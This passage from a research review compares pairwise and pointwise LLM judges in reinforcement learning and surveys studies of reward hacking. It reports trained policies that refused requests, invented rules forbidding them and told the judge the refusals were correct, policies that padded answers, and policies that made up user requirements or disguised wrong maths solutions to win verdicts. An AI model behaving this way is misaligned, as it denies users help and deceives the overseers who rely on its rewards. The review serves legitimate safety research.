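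With the weak judge, the share of new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement.

More accurate marking did not solve the problem. The three frontier models also compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained policy. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only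 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

The policy's answers got worse before it had satisfied the whole rubric. It met only 42.5% of the items that rewarded content, up from 27.6% before training. Pointwise scoring doesn't seem to have caused the decline. The frontier models compared pairs of answers in both evaluations, and only the rubric changed, so a pairwise judge with the same rubric would probably have rewarded the same padding.

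In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge to study how policies discover it. They gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers with an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, perhaps because rewarding good answers had also reinforced the feature. This explanation would apply equally to a pairwise judge with the same bias.

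### Changing the tone of the losing answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant features affect one format more than the other. The answers being judged were written by six language models in response to questions from MT-Bench. The judges were a small (3B) and a large (70B or 72B) model from each of the Llama and Qwen families.

Each judge first chose between two answers, either by comparing them in both orders or by scoring each from 1 to 7. Another model, o3-mini, then rewrote the answer the judge had not chosen. It made the answer more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct errors. The researchers counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

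| Change to the losing answer | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not consistently harder to sway. In pairwise comparisons, the large Llama model changed its verdict more often than the small one (37.8% against 32.8%), while the large Qwen model changed its verdict less often than the small one (32.3% against 38.0%).

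The researchers also made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive and recalculated a leaderboard. The three models rose considerably when the judge compared answers in pairs, and the ranking changed less when it scored answers individually.

### Robust scores or insensitive ones

A low flip rate does not prove that scoring resists these features, because a flip happens only if the rewritten answer overtakes the other one. Suppose two judges both value one answer at 6.3 and another at 6.0, and a confident tone adds 0.4 to the second. The judge that compares the answers changes its choice, because 6.4 is higher than 6.3. The judge that rounds its scores has the same bias, but it gives both answers a 6 before and after the change, so there is no flip.

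The definition also misses changes that could affect training. If one answer's score rises from 5 to 6 while the other's stays at 7, the judge still prefers the same answer, but the advantages change in a GRPO group of more than two answers.

Tripathi and colleagues seem to have used coarse scores. They describe using expected scores, which should rarely tie. But on a second dataset, where the answers in each pair were equally good, the judges gave identical scores to 85% to 93% of pairs, which suggests rounding. When the judges compared the answers directly, they declared ties in only 2% to 7% of pairs. Ties were correct for these pairs, but a judge that couldn't detect differences in quality would also have given them.

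A flip is a change from the judge's first choice, which may have been wrong, so some flips may have corrected mistakes. The study also did not include a neutral rewrite for comparison, so it is unclear how many flips came from rewriting alone.

Another of their experiments avoids most of these problems. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions that a program could check. One answer followed all three, and the others broke one, two or three. The two large judges usually recognised the better answer, whether they compared answers or scored them separately. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons, especially if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, while accuracy for separate scores hardly changed. A judge insensitive to quality could not have produced this result, because it would have failed to tell the original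 answers apart. But a judge can check formatting instructions without seeing another answer, so the result may not carry over to tasks such as creative writing.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with a wider range of instructions. It used 319 pairs from LLMBar in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked, and 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people.

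| Judge | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

The researchers used expected scores on the misleading pairs, so insensitivity can't explain why scoring did better there. They used plain scores on the ordinary pairs, so ties may explain part of comparing's lead. Scoring's advantage on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points with the weakest judge to two with GPT-4o.

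In 64 of 100 mistaken verdicts that the researchers read, the pairwise judge's explanation correctly described the worse answer's flaws, but the judge chose that answer anyway. Having the judge assess each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs to 78.1%, but lowered it by three points on ordinary pairs. For a group of eight rollouts, this would add only eight calls to the 28 needed to compare every pair, because the judge can reuse each assessment.

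Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found the opposite in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* They searched for short phrases that raise a judge's opinion of any text containing them, and these phrases worked much better against judges that score a single answer than against judges that compare two. Perhaps a second answer helps a judge recognise an inflated score but doesn't help it ignore a pleasant tone. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever raises the reward, so the results for these phrases may predict how a policy exploits a judge over a long training run better than the results for a single change of tone.

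### Evidence from trained policies

In creative writing, policies trained on comparisons have shown fewer signs of reward hacking than policies trained on scores. Jia and colleagues, who developed the comparison-based method BRPO, measured how much of each answer was unnecessary explanation or self-praise. Answers from a policy trained on scores had an average length of 1,872, of which 417 was such text. For the policy trained with BRPO, the averages were 1,292 and 58.

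*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training on rubric scores raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58 and led the policy to insert stray characters into its stories. A method that used pairwise rewards lowered the measure to 7.52.

Neither result shows the effect of the judging format alone. The BRPO run also used a different optimiser and a different type of reward model, and the second method gave the policy a training curriculum as well as pairwise rewards.

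An experiment in image generation suggests that part of the benefit may come from using win rates, even if the judge makes no comparisons. Wang and colleagues, who described illusory advantage, found that training directly on pointwise scores made the images drift towards a dark style. When they instead used the same scores to work out which image in each pair would win, and trained on the resulting win rates, the drift was much smaller. The images stayed in the same order, but an image with an unusually high score stood out less. A developer could try this without any extra judging, though the evidence covers only one kind of drift.

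Maths problems allow a more direct test because researchers know the correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy on verdicts from a weaker Gemini model that judged one solution at a time. The policy learned to make wrong solutions convincing, so its reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. Averaging eight verdicts for each reward did not prevent the hacking.

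In a preliminary experiment, a reward based on pairwise preferences led to hacking even faster. This is some evidence against pairwise judging, but comparing answers is less useful in maths than in writing, because a maths answer is right or wrong regardless of the other answer.

Kenton and colleagues had more success with a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

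### When the judge reasons first

Liu and colleagues, who use a judge's expected score as the reward, tested pairwise and pointwise judges using a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the gold-standard judge of answers. It labelled the training data for smaller Qwen3 judges, which then supplied the rewards for training policies. Because the gold-standard judge did not supply those rewards, its evaluation of a policy could show whether the policy had merely learned to get high rewards from the smaller judge.

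Some of the smaller judges gave a verdict immediately, while others were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned before giving a verdict. Most experiments used pointwise judges and three starting policies, which trained for up to 1,200 steps.

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. Giving that judge rubrics written by the gold judge did not prevent it either, nor did penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point.

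With 4B and 8B judges that reasoned, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers then inspected 100 examples of a Llama-3.1-8B policy's outputs and found that it consistently refused requests, invented rules that forbade them and told the judge that its refusals were correct. The judges' instructions already warned against answers written to manipulate them, and more specific warnings did not help the gold judge detect this behavior.

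The pairwise experiment was much smaller, with one judge size (8B) and one starting policy (Llama-3.1-8B), and it used all-pairs win rates as the reward. The outcome was similar. Training with the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, and training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that got high ratings from the gold judge by writing manipulative text. Some of this text added requirements to the user's request, which could make the competing answer look worse.

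Both manipulative policies did well on Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These scores include the benchmark's adjustment for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

In the second row, the 8B policy scores nearly as high as o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, but its score reflects how well it could mislead GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements that the policy had made up as if they came from the user, and it marked down competing answers for not meeting them. Without the style adjustment, the policy scored even higher, at 99.2% and 97.2%.

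The large gap on hard prompts between the two Llama policies does not establish that pairwise judges teach more effective manipulation, because the judges differed in size (8B for the pairwise judge, 4B for the pointwise one). Arena-Hard also compares answers, so the policy trained with the pairwise judge had practised against the benchmark's format. The starting policy matters too, because the other two models trained with pointwise judges did not reach the same level on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues did not run a larger pairwise experiment because training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one.

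### Judging format and judge strength

Tripathi and colleagues' results, supported by Jeong and colleagues', are good evidence that an attractive style influences comparisons more than scores when nobody has trained a policy against the judge. Liu and colleagues' results show that a policy can learn to exploit either format. Switching from comparisons to scores may therefore remove one weakness, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking.

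Neither study shows which format a policy exploits sooner. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges in both formats, but they tracked the pointwise policies by the gold judge's scores and the pairwise policies by their win rate against GPT-4o, so the two sets of training curves aren't comparable.

Judge strength seems to matter more than format, but accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor measure of strength. In Liu and colleagues' pointwise experiments, a 14B judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, and a 4B judge that did reason scored 85.9. Yet the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained with the 14B judge and held up for those trained with the 4B judge. Another 4B judge, which learned to reason without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, had a similar agreement score of 85.1, but its policies were hacking in the ordinary way by the end of training.

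A stronger judge can also make reward hacking harder to detect. When a policy exploits a weak judge, the scores from a better judge usually diverge from the weak judge's scores, which exposes the problem. The policies trained with reasoning judges learned tricks that also worked on the gold judge and GPT-4.1, so the scores rose together.

Checking a policy with a judge that uses a different format is no more reliable. One of the policies that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for a policy trained without the bonus. But the policy trained with the bonus scored almost ten points lower on a strict test of instruction following. Liu and colleagues discovered the manipulation by reading their policy's outputs. A developer who relied on the gold judge's scores would have released one of the last checkpoints, after the policy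 had stopped answering the user.
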